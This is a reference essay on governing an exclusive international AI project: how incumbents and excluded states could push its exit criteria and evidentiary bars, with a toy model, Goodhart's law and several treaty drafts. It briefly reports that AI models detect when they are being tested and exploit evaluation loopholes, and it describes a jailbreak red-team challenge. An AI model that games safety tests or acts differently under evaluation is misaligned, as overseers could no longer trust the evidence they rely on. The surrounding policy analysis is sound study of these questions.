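# Manipulating the exit criteria of an exclusive international AI project

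## What an exclusive AI project is and who gains by moving its exit

An exclusive AI project would hold the sole right, under an agreement among states, to develop the most capable artificial intelligence. No such project exists, but a few researchers have proposed one as a way to keep a dangerous technology in a single, closely watched place until people know how to control it. If that is the reason for exclusivity, it should end once people can control the technology, and somebody has to decide when that is. The exit criterion is the condition that must be met before exclusivity ends or loosens. The evidentiary bar is the amount and kind of evidence needed to show that the criterion has been met. Members that benefit from exclusivity (the incumbents) would have reasons to raise the bar, and states shut out of the work would have reasons to lower it.

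Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" has a fairly settled meaning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only reads medical scans. This year's frontier systems will soon be ordinary, so a rule about frontier AI covers different systems each year unless someone sets a threshold.

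Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on how agents reason and delegate, describes it as building a system that "can be trusted to help with the human's goals", and names two difficulties. People cannot write down their goals exactly enough to hand them to the system. The system is also useful only if it can do things its makers cannot, so they must judge the trustworthiness of something more capable than they are. Supporters of an exclusive project worry that a very capable but badly aligned system could escape human control, and that rival developers in a hurry are likely to build one.

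### The consortium proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose such a project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The three object to oversight proposals in which an inspector examines an AI system only after its developer has built it. Since a system may gain dangerous abilities during training, they argue, the overseer has to be present during training and able to stop it. They see no way to do this worldwide except to have all such training happen in one facility.

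Only the consortium would be allowed to train models using more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and everyone else would face a moratorium. Signatory states would require cloud-computing companies to block any larger training run, and would check one another's enforcement. States that refused to sign, or signed and did not comply, would face export controls on advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before.

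Researchers inside the facility would work slowly, starting with models about as capable as the largest existing ones (GPT-4, at the time) and trying to make them provably safe. They would expand a little if they succeeded, and otherwise stop building and wait for new evidence. All signatories would receive the benefits, at first scientific results and later the economic value of general-purpose systems. Hausenloy and colleagues want every nation to be able to join, but they accept that security may require narrow participation in the most advanced research. A state could therefore be excluded either by staying outside or by signing and receiving benefits without any real share in the work.

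They leave the politics aside and set no condition for ending the monopoly. Miotti later came closer to setting one. In recommendations addressed to the British AI Safety Summit of 2023, Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, would require developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety before building a powerful system. He contrasts this with the companies' voluntary policies, which he reads as letting development continue until an auditor finds a danger. The consortium could build more powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had "compelling affirmative evidence" that they could do so safely. But this condition applies only to the consortium and leaves open when anyone else could build such systems.

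Versions of the idea were still being discussed in late 2026. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told employees in October about three proposals that the industry had discussed. One of them, as The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* retold it, would merge the main laboratories or channel their research through one international consortium, which would supply frontier models to participating nations. As described there, the plan includes no ban on other developers, so it is looser than the 2023 consortium. Altman reportedly prefers an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Miotti's position had become stricter by then. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) called on governments to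 prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, without waiting for another warning.

### Why the monopoly would need an end, and why evidence would decide it

The simplest argument for eventually ending the project's monopoly is that states would accept it only because open development is dangerous. If open development stopped being dangerous, they would have no reason left to accept the monopoly.

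One objection to an exclusive project is that it concentrates power. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario by six researchers who expect the present race to end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In their preferred future, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, but all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. People can evidently want a long delay without wanting a monopoly. OpenAI similarly argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, though as a competitor it has an obvious interest in the claim. Hausenloy and colleagues would reply that a few companies already dominate the field, and that a consortium of states would be an improvement. That may be true, but the consortium would still be a single body that nobody could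 overtake, and how much that matters depends on how long the arrangement lasts.

The consortium paper's three authors concede in their list of limitations that a variety of research groups and approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. If so, the monopoly slows the research that is supposed to make it unnecessary.

Enforcement is a more practical problem, because a limit on computing power works only while computing power remains a good guide to how capable a model is. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a better model each year. The proposed remedy is to lower the limit over time, but this brings more developers under the ban, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a falling limit may eventually become unworkable. A monopoly with no planned end may then end anyway, as outsiders learn to build powerful systems below the limit.

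States that want the monopoly to end eventually could fix a date, as patent law does, but the danger might not have passed by then. They could leave the decision to a vote, but the outcome would then depend on the balance of power among the voters. Basing the exit on evidence ties the end of the monopoly to the reason for having it, so a monopoly justified by safety leads almost automatically to an evidence-based exit. The same approach can apply without a monopoly. OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence that can loosen as confidence in safety grows, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

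Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They also find that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Someone will have to judge ambiguous findings, and that person or body is the verifier. OpenAI concedes that interpreting its proposed standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". The parties also need a default rule, which determines whether exclusivity continues or lapses if they cannot agree. A party that prefers the default outcome only has to prevent agreement.

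### Two directions of manipulation

Incumbents can set a standard that nothing can meet. They might demand proof where other dangerous industries accept strong evidence, or raise the standard each time somebody comes close to meeting it. They might also leave the standard alone and limit the evidence available to meet it, which would be easy in an exclusive project because only its own staff could study the most capable systems.

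The selfish motive for moving the exit is monopoly rent, which is what an incumbent gains from exclusivity itself, apart from any gain in safety. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium's general-purpose systems to automate a large fraction of economic tasks, so the rent could be very large. It also includes military advantage and the jobs of the people who run the project.

But an incumbent that earned no rent could still have good reasons for a high bar. Opening the field may be impossible to undo, because a method that many laboratories know stays known. Bengio and colleagues report that the tests are unreliable. And a technique that is safe in one guarded facility may be unsafe in the hands of forty developers with uneven security, so evidence that satisfied the consortium about its own work would not automatically settle whether to open the field. This last reason is sound, but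 it is also convenient for incumbents, because it lets them argue without contradiction that their own systems are safe enough to scale up and that the field is too dangerous to open.

Critics already accuse a much milder scheme of protecting incumbents. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they say it would shield the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Unlike an exclusive project, the planned body would set standards without barring anyone from AI development, and the critics have interests of their own (Meta competes with the three, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who builds models). Still, if a voluntary standards body is accused of protecting incumbents, a legal monopoly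 would face the same accusation every time the verifier found that the exit criteria had not been met.

Excluded states can push the other way, for exit criteria that any system would meet. They could press for a test that current systems already pass, or treat a developer's paperwork as a finding of safety. They could also engage in safetywashing, which means presenting evidence of something else, such as general capability, as evidence of safety (discussed in a later section). Their selfish motive is to gain access to the markets, scientific results and weapons that the incumbents have, while other people bear most of the risk of an accident.

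Excluded states have honest reasons at least as strong as the incumbents'. They see the monopoly itself as a danger, one they bear without a vote. The benefits of AI are also already unevenly spread. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to their assessment, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for information technology, calls fair access to computing power and data essential for the Global South. Excluded states may also distrust whoever judges whether AI is safe. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that an accord American companies signed at the White House in September leaves audits to the companies' own boards and creates no public authority to receive reports, while governments of the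 Global South look on. A government that sees such oversight has some reason to discount a verdict of "unsafe" from people who profit from that verdict.

Outsiders do not always want lax rules, though. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr urge states such as India, Japan, Brazil and South Africa to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before deployment and independent audits. Those states are outside the leading group, and LaForge and Orr advise them to ask for more safety evidence than the leaders now supply.

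### A small model of the bar

The following model makes the two pressures comparable. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from none of the proposals.

A party must choose between keeping the field closed and opening it. Let p be its confidence that opening is safe, B the benefit if opening is safe, and L the loss if it is unsafe, both measured against staying closed. Opening is worthwhile on average when p × B > (1 − p) × L, which is equivalent to p > L/(L + B). The threshold L/(L + B) is the party's evidentiary bar.

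Now suppose that the party is an incumbent with monopoly rent R. It loses R on opening whether or not opening turns out to be safe, so its bar rises to (L+R)/(L+B). An excluded state that gains G from access in either case has a bar of (L−G)/(L+B). Take a loss of 90 and a benefit of 10, in whatever units one likes:

| Party | Bar | Value with L = 90, B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | L/(L+B) | 0.90 |
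| Incumbent, R = 5 | (L+R)/(L+B) | 0.95 |
| Incumbent, R = 10 | (L+R)/(L+B) | 1.00 |
| Excluded state, G = 40 | (L−G)/(L+B) | 0.50 |

The neutral party accepts a 10% chance of being wrong, and a rent of 5 halves that. In general, the chance of failure that an incumbent tolerates is (B−R)/(L+B). Once R equals B the tolerance is zero, and since p cannot exceed 1, no evidence is enough. This takes a rent of only 10, a ninth of the feared loss, whereas an excluded state would need a G of 90 to reach the opposite extreme and open on no evidence at all. The asymmetry comes from assuming that L is far larger than B, as most people who favour exclusivity do. (With L and B both at 50, R and G would each have to reach 50.) So on the premises most favourable to an exclusive project, a fairly modest rent is enough to make the incumbent refuse to open whatever the evidence.

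The excluded state's figure is probably too low. The model assumes it receives G even if opening ends in disaster, but the gains from access would not survive a disaster on the scale that supporters of exclusivity fear. If G arrives only in the safe case, the bar becomes L/(L+B+G), or about 0.64 with the same numbers, and it stays above zero however large G is. The incumbent's figure needs no similar correction, because the incumbent loses its rent on opening whether or not disaster follows.

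A high bar does not by itself prove bad faith. A party with no rent that puts the loss at 190 instead of 90 also arrives at 0.95, and one that puts it at 9,990 arrives at 0.999, which no test now in use could plausibly support. Someone who sees no benefit in opening, as a supporter of a lasting ban on superintelligence might, has B = 0 and honestly demands certainty. A low bar does not prove private gain either, since a state that thinks L and B are equal will open at 0.50 without any. Outsiders can see the bar a party asks for, but not its L, B or R. In principle, the other parties could test the incumbent's motive by compensating it for R on opening. Its bar in the model would then fall back to 0.90, while a bar based on fear of a large loss would not move.

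The model makes several simplifications. It treats opening the field as all or nothing, though states could do it in stages. It assigns no risk to staying closed, though an exclusive project could have an accident or abuse its position, and no value to waiting, though better evidence might arrive next year. It leaves out bargaining, so it cannot predict whose bar prevails, which the verifier and the default rule help determine. It also assumes that every party takes p as given. This last assumption leaves out a large part of the problem, because an incumbent can agree to a bar of 0.90 and then keep measured confidence from reaching it.

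### Goodhart's law

Confidence in safety must come from measurements, and measurements change once decisions depend on them. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people are rewarded for doing well on it.

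Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and who accepts whatever scores above a cut-off. An exit criterion works the same way. The goal is for opening to be safe, the metric is whatever the verifier can test, and the cut-off is the standard of evidence required. The everyday examples below come from *New paper* (2018), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Garrabrant worked on the classification.

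- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6'3".
- Extremal: at extreme values the usual link between score and goal may not hold. The tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the score and the goal go together, yet forcing the score up does nothing for the goal. Somebody who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball.
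- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, bend the score. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Each form of Goodhart's law has a counterpart in an exit test. In the regressional form, many laboratories apply to enter the field and the verifier admits the top scorers. Some will have scored well by luck, so the admitted group will on average be less safe than its scores indicate. In the extremal form, tests validated on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones, which only the exclusive project would have. In the causal form, developers train a system on the test, which raises its score without changing its conduct elsewhere. The adversarial form covers lobbying over the choice of metric and selective reporting by either side. AI adds a problem that older regimes never faced, because the system under test may itself distort the result. The models in Bengio and colleagues'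 findings that tell tests from real use are doing this without any government asking them to.

An incumbent protecting its rent wants a lower score, and it can get one by choosing tests that no current system passes or by putting little effort into the research that would improve the results. This is adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, except that the incumbent pushes the score down. Most discussions of Goodhart's law assume that everyone wants a higher score.

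The damage from this pressure depends on the size of the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which version applies depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. If such gaps are rare, a verifier who insists on ever higher scores wastes effort. If they are common enough, the highest scores may come from the systems that the test misjudges worst, and a stricter cut-off makes the decision worse. Nobody knows which case holds for AI safety tests, so requiring higher scores is not necessarily the cautious choice.

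The four forms also tend to appear at different times. *Embedded Agency* orders them roughly by how hard people or machines must be optimising before each one appears: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. The adversarial form is especially hard to observe early, because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating the metric. If a metric worked well in years when nobody's rights depended on it, that is therefore only weak support for making it the exit criterion of a monopoly.

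## Exit clauses in the proposals for an exclusive AI project

Hausenloy and colleagues gave their 2023 consortium a monopoly but included no clause for ending it, and most later proposals cover exit almost as briefly. Only one of the later proposals describes an exclusive project. The others would halt frontier development everywhere, so no state would hold an exclusive right or earn a monopoly rent. They are still relevant because anyone who drafts a halt also has to decide when it ends and who can end it.

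The later proposal for an exclusive project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress research note. The United States and eight other founding countries would pay one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. Among the proposals for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses the treaty's fifteen articles. A similar draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies a 2025 book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's. The shortest text is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence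 of October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* prints in full.

| Text | What would end the restrictions | Who decides | If the parties cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | No clause | No clause | Monopoly continues |
| Forethought | "Definitive arrangements" within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that is sooner | Probably two thirds of the votes | No clause |
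| Scher and colleagues | Suggested conditions in the paper, none in the treaty's article on duration | United States and China, by consensus | Halt continues |
| If Anyone Builds It | No clause | Every party, for an amendment | Ban continues |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | No clause | Ban continues |

### Proposals that set no end

Hausenloy and colleagues would create the consortium by treaty, so treaty law would supply the exit terms they leave out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper on how such agreements might end, quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under the convention, states can end a treaty at any time "by consent of all the parties", and a party generally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. An incumbent could therefore keep the treaty in force by withholding its consent,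 without manipulating the evidence. If it chose to argue from evidence instead, the consortium's secrecy rules would help, because few outsiders could contradict a claim that the science was not ready. Scientists would risk prison for disclosing classified work, and the consortium would vet its findings before sharing them even with researchers from signatory countries.

Excluded states could also weaken the monopoly more slowly, by opposing reductions in the computing limit, which the consortium would have to keep lowering. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24, the consortium's limit, in a little over four years. Each reduction would require a decision, and a signatory without a real share in the project could oppose every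 one on respectable grounds, such as the burden on universities and small firms. If the limit were not lowered, the monopoly would erode without any finding of safety.

The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It has a similar gap between its formal exit and its practical one. It "shall be of unlimited duration". A third of the parties must support an amendment for it to be formally considered, and all parties must then accept it. But the treaty's technical staff can propose a change to the computing thresholds, and the Executive Council can approve it by a majority of the members present and voting. The council has 15 seats and a quorum of two thirds, so six votes could be enough. Finke points out that raising a computing limit far enough is equivalent to ending the agreement. The draft reserves "fundamental revisions" of an article's purpose for the amendment procedure, but sets no figure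 above which raising a threshold counts as fundamental.

States that want access could campaign for the council's ten regionally elected seats and then vote to raise the threshold. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which hold the other seats, could not outvote them, but they could deny the council a quorum if they and one ally stayed away.

Scher and colleagues close this gap by leaving every important decision to two states. Their Executive Council, initially the United States and China, acts by unanimous consensus, and MIRI adds that its members can veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the council need not adopt. Scher and colleagues consider this arrangement a strength because it helps the agreement resist short-term pressure to relax the limits. They also want a halt that can continue "even if world leaders later came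 to believe a shorter one was acceptable".

That default rule is deliberate, and it favours whichever of the two states prefers the halt. A halt earns nobody monopoly profits, but it does preserve the states' current ranking in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and they accept that the agreement gives up the American lead. A government that expected to lose a reopened race would have a selfish reason to prolong the halt, and under this draft it might hold a veto. The other government would gain little by leaving. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still face "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes as a last resort.

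### Proposals with a date

Forethought wants "at least a short-term monopoly on the development of AGI", mainly so that the project can slow down or pause during dangerous periods. Its draft treaty is labeled interim and requires members to make definitive arrangements within five years of the arrival of AGI, and by 2045 at the latest. The draft does not require those arrangements to end the monopoly, so members could meet the deadline by making the monopoly permanent. It also has no provision for a missed deadline. The interim treaty would presumably stay in force, which would benefit the incumbents.

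An incumbent would also gain by delaying the finding that AGI has arrived. Forethought defines AGI as a system that can do "essentially all" economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. A member could argue that the system still cannot replace one profession, or that it costs too much to run, even though the project sets its prices. An expert committee decides doubtful cases. Appointing the committee is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, and a simple majority settles everything outside that list. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could probably choose the committee alone, and it could also change the computing threshold above which outsiders need the project's approval.

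Amending the treaty is a major decision. In the main proposal it takes two thirds of the votes plus the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, so at least six of the nine. The draft treaty keeps only the requirement for two thirds of the votes. Companies may buy shares but may not vote, and the draft leaves open whether their shares drop out of the count. If companies bought the whole 23% on offer to later investors and those shares did drop out, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could amend the treaty without anyone's help. The missing phrase about founding members is therefore the main check on the largest incumbent. (It may be a simple oversight, in a note that expects to be wrong in its specifics.)

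Excluded states would instead argue that AGI had already arrived, so that the five years would start sooner. A premature finding would do less harm here than under a direct exit criterion, because it would only bring a negotiation forward. But the excluded states would negotiate from a weak position. The project intends to build superintelligence eventually, and by the deadline it might have had AGI for five years while everyone else had agreed to stop training frontier models.

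Two of the proposals for a halt also use dates. *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan, aims first to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In the last phase, with "a stable international system in place", researchers would build the scientific foundations for powerful AI under human control. The AI Futures Project proposes a delay to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready.

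Nobody can fake an exit date, but negotiators can fight over it beforehand, and it does not measure safety. Whether the system is "stable" is easier to dispute. An incumbent could cite any quarrel among members as evidence that the system was still unstable, and a secret programme in an excluded state would support that claim.

### Scientific consensus and public support

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that nobody should lift before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and also "strong public buy-in". It is a petition, so it is no surprise that it names no verifier and no numbers. But Scher and colleagues cite it as a starting point for their treaty, and scientific consensus returns in their own list of possible conditions for lifting the halt:

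- an alignment research field with a record, over years, of solving alignment-related problems;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds "with due caution".

World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability. An incumbent that wanted to delay the exit could argue for these additions by citing concern about jobs, for example. This would make the criteria harder to meet without making any single condition unreasonable. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of being met by some date, the probability of meeting them all would be 41% with the original four conditions and 21% with all seven. In practice the conditions are probably correlated, which would make the drop smaller.

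A consensus rule also gives power to minorities. If "broad" meant nine experts in ten, slightly more than a tenth of them could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A party that wanted the ban to last could fund and publicise the dissenters, most of whom would be sincere, without having to win the scientific argument.

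Excluded states would do better to argue about who counts as an expert. They could ask for seats for each national academy of sciences, or for engineers from industries that want access. The dispute would be hard to settle on the merits, because in an exclusive project only the incumbents' staff would have examined the systems.

Finke considers expert consensus a serious option. He expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would yield "many contradictory responses and no clear majority", but thinks that beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent. That may be right, but a successful halt would prevent the most dangerous systems from being built, and so remove some of the evidence that might make beliefs converge.

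He then asks what an expert council would have to decide. It could estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. (As printed, his rule ends the agreement if catastrophe is substantially *less* likely with it, which must be a mistake for the reverse.) Governments might reject the estimate because they weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently, or because they are more or less cautious than the council, and he thinks this loss of sovereignty would deter some from signing. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a published list of problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Such a list would be harder to manipulate later, so both sides would focus on what went into it.

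Public buy-in is even vaguer. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex's (2025) forum repost of the text, quoted a poll in which only 5% supported fast, unregulated development and 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait for some form of proof. An incumbent could cite such figures for years as evidence that buy-in was lacking. But the answers depend on the question, and excluded states could commission a poll that asked about access to medicines. The statement also doesn't specify whose public counts. If every country's public counted, the government of an excluded state could manufacture support at home. If only the members' publics counted, people in excluded states would have no say.

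### Finke's desiderata and his table

Finke's paper is the only one of these texts that is mainly about the exit. It assumes an agreement that limits the computing power used to train an AI, as in the proposal by Scher and colleagues. The NATO states and China have signed the agreement, but some less capable states have not. There is no exclusive project in this scenario. All signatories accept the same limit, none of them can switch off another's chips, and they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke calls any condition for raising the limit a relaxation condition, and any condition for permanently ending the agreement a termination condition.

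He first looks for precedents in eight regimes, including nuclear arms treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None of them sets criteria that would void the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave early. An AI agreement that ends based on evidence would therefore have no model among the best-known comparable treaties.

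Finke proposes four desiderata for a relaxation condition:

- Accuracy: the condition captures whether people have adequately addressed the risks, even while some actors work to satisfy it regardless of its intent and others work to keep the agreement in force.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a state whose assessment changes has a plausible way out.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell when the condition is met, from evidence that all signatories trust.
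- Precedent: something similar has worked in earlier agreements.

He ranks them in that order, on the assumption that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He also notes that accuracy and verifiability generally pull against each other, because progress in research is hard to measure without ambiguity. His grades are qualitative judgements:

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
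|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions specified later | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

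No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Judging by Finke's own examples, some of the grades also look too high if someone is trying to cheat.

One proposed exit criterion is the absence of incidents, but Finke warns that someone who wanted to prevent the restrictions from being relaxed could cause incidents on purpose. A database he cites counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them (57%) to malicious actors, so a staged incident would be hard to pick out. Excluded states could try to lower the count by blaming the user instead of the AI system, and Finke concedes that it may be unclear whether the system, its user, its owner or its manufacturer caused the harm. These problems make it hard to accept that the criterion's verifiability is "high". Finke also makes the more basic objection that an absence of accidents under restrictions does not show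 that development would be safe without them.

The exit condition most relevant to an exclusive project is the creation of a global project, which Scher and colleagues also include. Finke observes that if the agreement requires a particular state's participation, that state gains considerable influence over whether the agreement stays in force, because it can keep the condition from being met by staying out of the project. Incumbents could also prevent the condition from being met by setting entry terms that the required state was bound to refuse. Even if the parties met the condition honestly, everyone outside the project would remain under the old limit. The halt would have become an exclusive project, and the parties would still need an exit from that. Finke expects them to settle how to exit "under significantly more favorable conditions". This may be true for safety research, but by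 then the project's members would have a monopoly rent to protect, which signatories of a common limit do not have.

Preparedness, meaning safety research together with society's ability to cope, gets the only high grade for accuracy. Finke's candidate tests show how much would depend on the details. In one published experiment, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. Many succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all of them. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An excluded state would ask for the first kind of test, while an incumbent would ask for the public version and insist on no harmful answers at all, or would demand mathematical proof of safety, which many AI developers consider unattainable.

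Finke also suggests that each signatory might have to submit a report on its plans for advanced AI. This requirement would let any signatory delay relaxation by filing late. According to his appendix, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted their required climate plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

A fixed time limit is harder to distort, though Finke expects developers to prepare for the expiry date and lobbyists to focus on the renewal vote. Renewal can also make a temporary arrangement permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. The treaty had no evidence test and created no joint project, so it is evidence only that states sometimes make an arrangement permanent when its term runs out.

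### The five-year recommendation and its fallback

Finke's recommendation combines three of the conditions. The agreement would end after five years, during which the signatories would set up an organisation to propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic societal developments. If the parties cannot agree on the relaxation conditions by then, "they may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it". A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice. Leaving the relaxation conditions until later follows the ozone treaties, in which states promised research in 1985 and agreed on binding limits two years later. Finke's version would impose its restrictions from the start and defer only the conditions for relaxing them.

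He does not say what would happen in a complete deadlock. The agreement would apparently lapse after its five-year term, because extending it requires the signatories' consent. A signatory that wanted no limit would therefore only have to refuse twice, once to the conditions and once to the extension.

Finke requires the parties' agreement because it "prevents conditions that are either too lax or too strict". But because lapse is the default, the requirement protects mainly against conditions that are too strict. A government that finds the proposed conditions too strict can refuse them and get an outcome it prefers. If a government that finds them too lax refuses, it gets no conditions at all, which it likes even less, so it will usually give way. The threat of deadlock therefore pulls the conditions towards the least cautious signatory, even if nobody carries it out.

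This may be tolerable in Finke's scenario. If every signatory feared unrestricted AI the way governments feared nuclear war, they would all dread a lapse and have good reason to settle. His fallback depends heavily on that shared fear lasting five years, but elsewhere in the paper he expects governments' views of AI to change faster than their views in other policy areas.

An exclusive project would change who gains from blocking an agreement. If exclusivity lapsed without one, incumbents would lose their rent, so they would want to agree, and a signatory without a real share in the project would have the leverage. Under the drafts in which restrictions continue by default, incumbents have the leverage. Finke's fallback would reward a party that blocks agreement whether or not the project is exclusive, but in an exclusive project that party would more often be one without a real share.

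Incumbents could still underfund the new organisation or argue about its staffing until the fifth year arrived with no credible conditions proposed. Cautious signatories would probably vote for the extension rather than face an abrupt lapse, giving the incumbents seven years of monopoly instead of five. Finke also mentions a variation that requires the consent of only a designated group of signatories. This would stop a lone outsider from blocking, but the contest would then be over who is in the group, and incumbents would start with the advantage.

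Finke bases the withdrawal clause's four months on a scenario in which a non-signatory acquires enough chips to train at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and he wants signatories to have time to stay ahead. An excluded state could therefore unsettle the agreement by announcing a data centre, and a signatory that wanted to leave could treat the announcement as its extraordinary event. Finke would drop the clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

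In an exclusive project, the clause would also let an incumbent leave after four months with its scientists and whatever they had learned. Scher and colleagues try to prevent a departing state from racing ahead by making it give up its chips, but their draft has no similar provision for knowledge.

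## Microsoft, OpenAI and the contract that was to end at AGI

No state has tried any of these exit clauses, but Microsoft and OpenAI had a similar arrangement for almost seven years. In July 2019 Microsoft obtained rights to OpenAI's technology that were to end at AGI. The companies revised their agreement several times and apparently dropped the AGI milestone in April 2026. Neither had announced by then that OpenAI had reached it.

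The arrangement differs from an exclusive project in three ways. Microsoft's exclusivity covered the output of one developer, so Google, Anthropic and everyone else remained free to build frontier AI. The milestone measured capability, not safety. Microsoft was the incumbent, since it benefited from exclusivity, but for years the verifier was OpenAI, which stood to gain from ending it. In an exclusive project, the incumbents would more likely control the verifier.

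| Terms | Who could find that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would then have lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board alone | Rights to AGI and anything after it |
| 2023 (press reports) | OpenAI's board, using a method that Microsoft approved for the profit test | Its exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an independent panel agreed | Exclusivity, its share of revenue and its access to research methods |
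| April 2026 | Nobody, in the published terms | Nothing, in the published terms |

### A definition without a test

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that building a product would distract it from research, so it would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology. By his account, OpenAI could hold back even a system that fell short of AGI.

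The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The 36-page contract, which became public years later as a court exhibit, instead defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces nearly the same phrase to the charter that OpenAI published in 2018.

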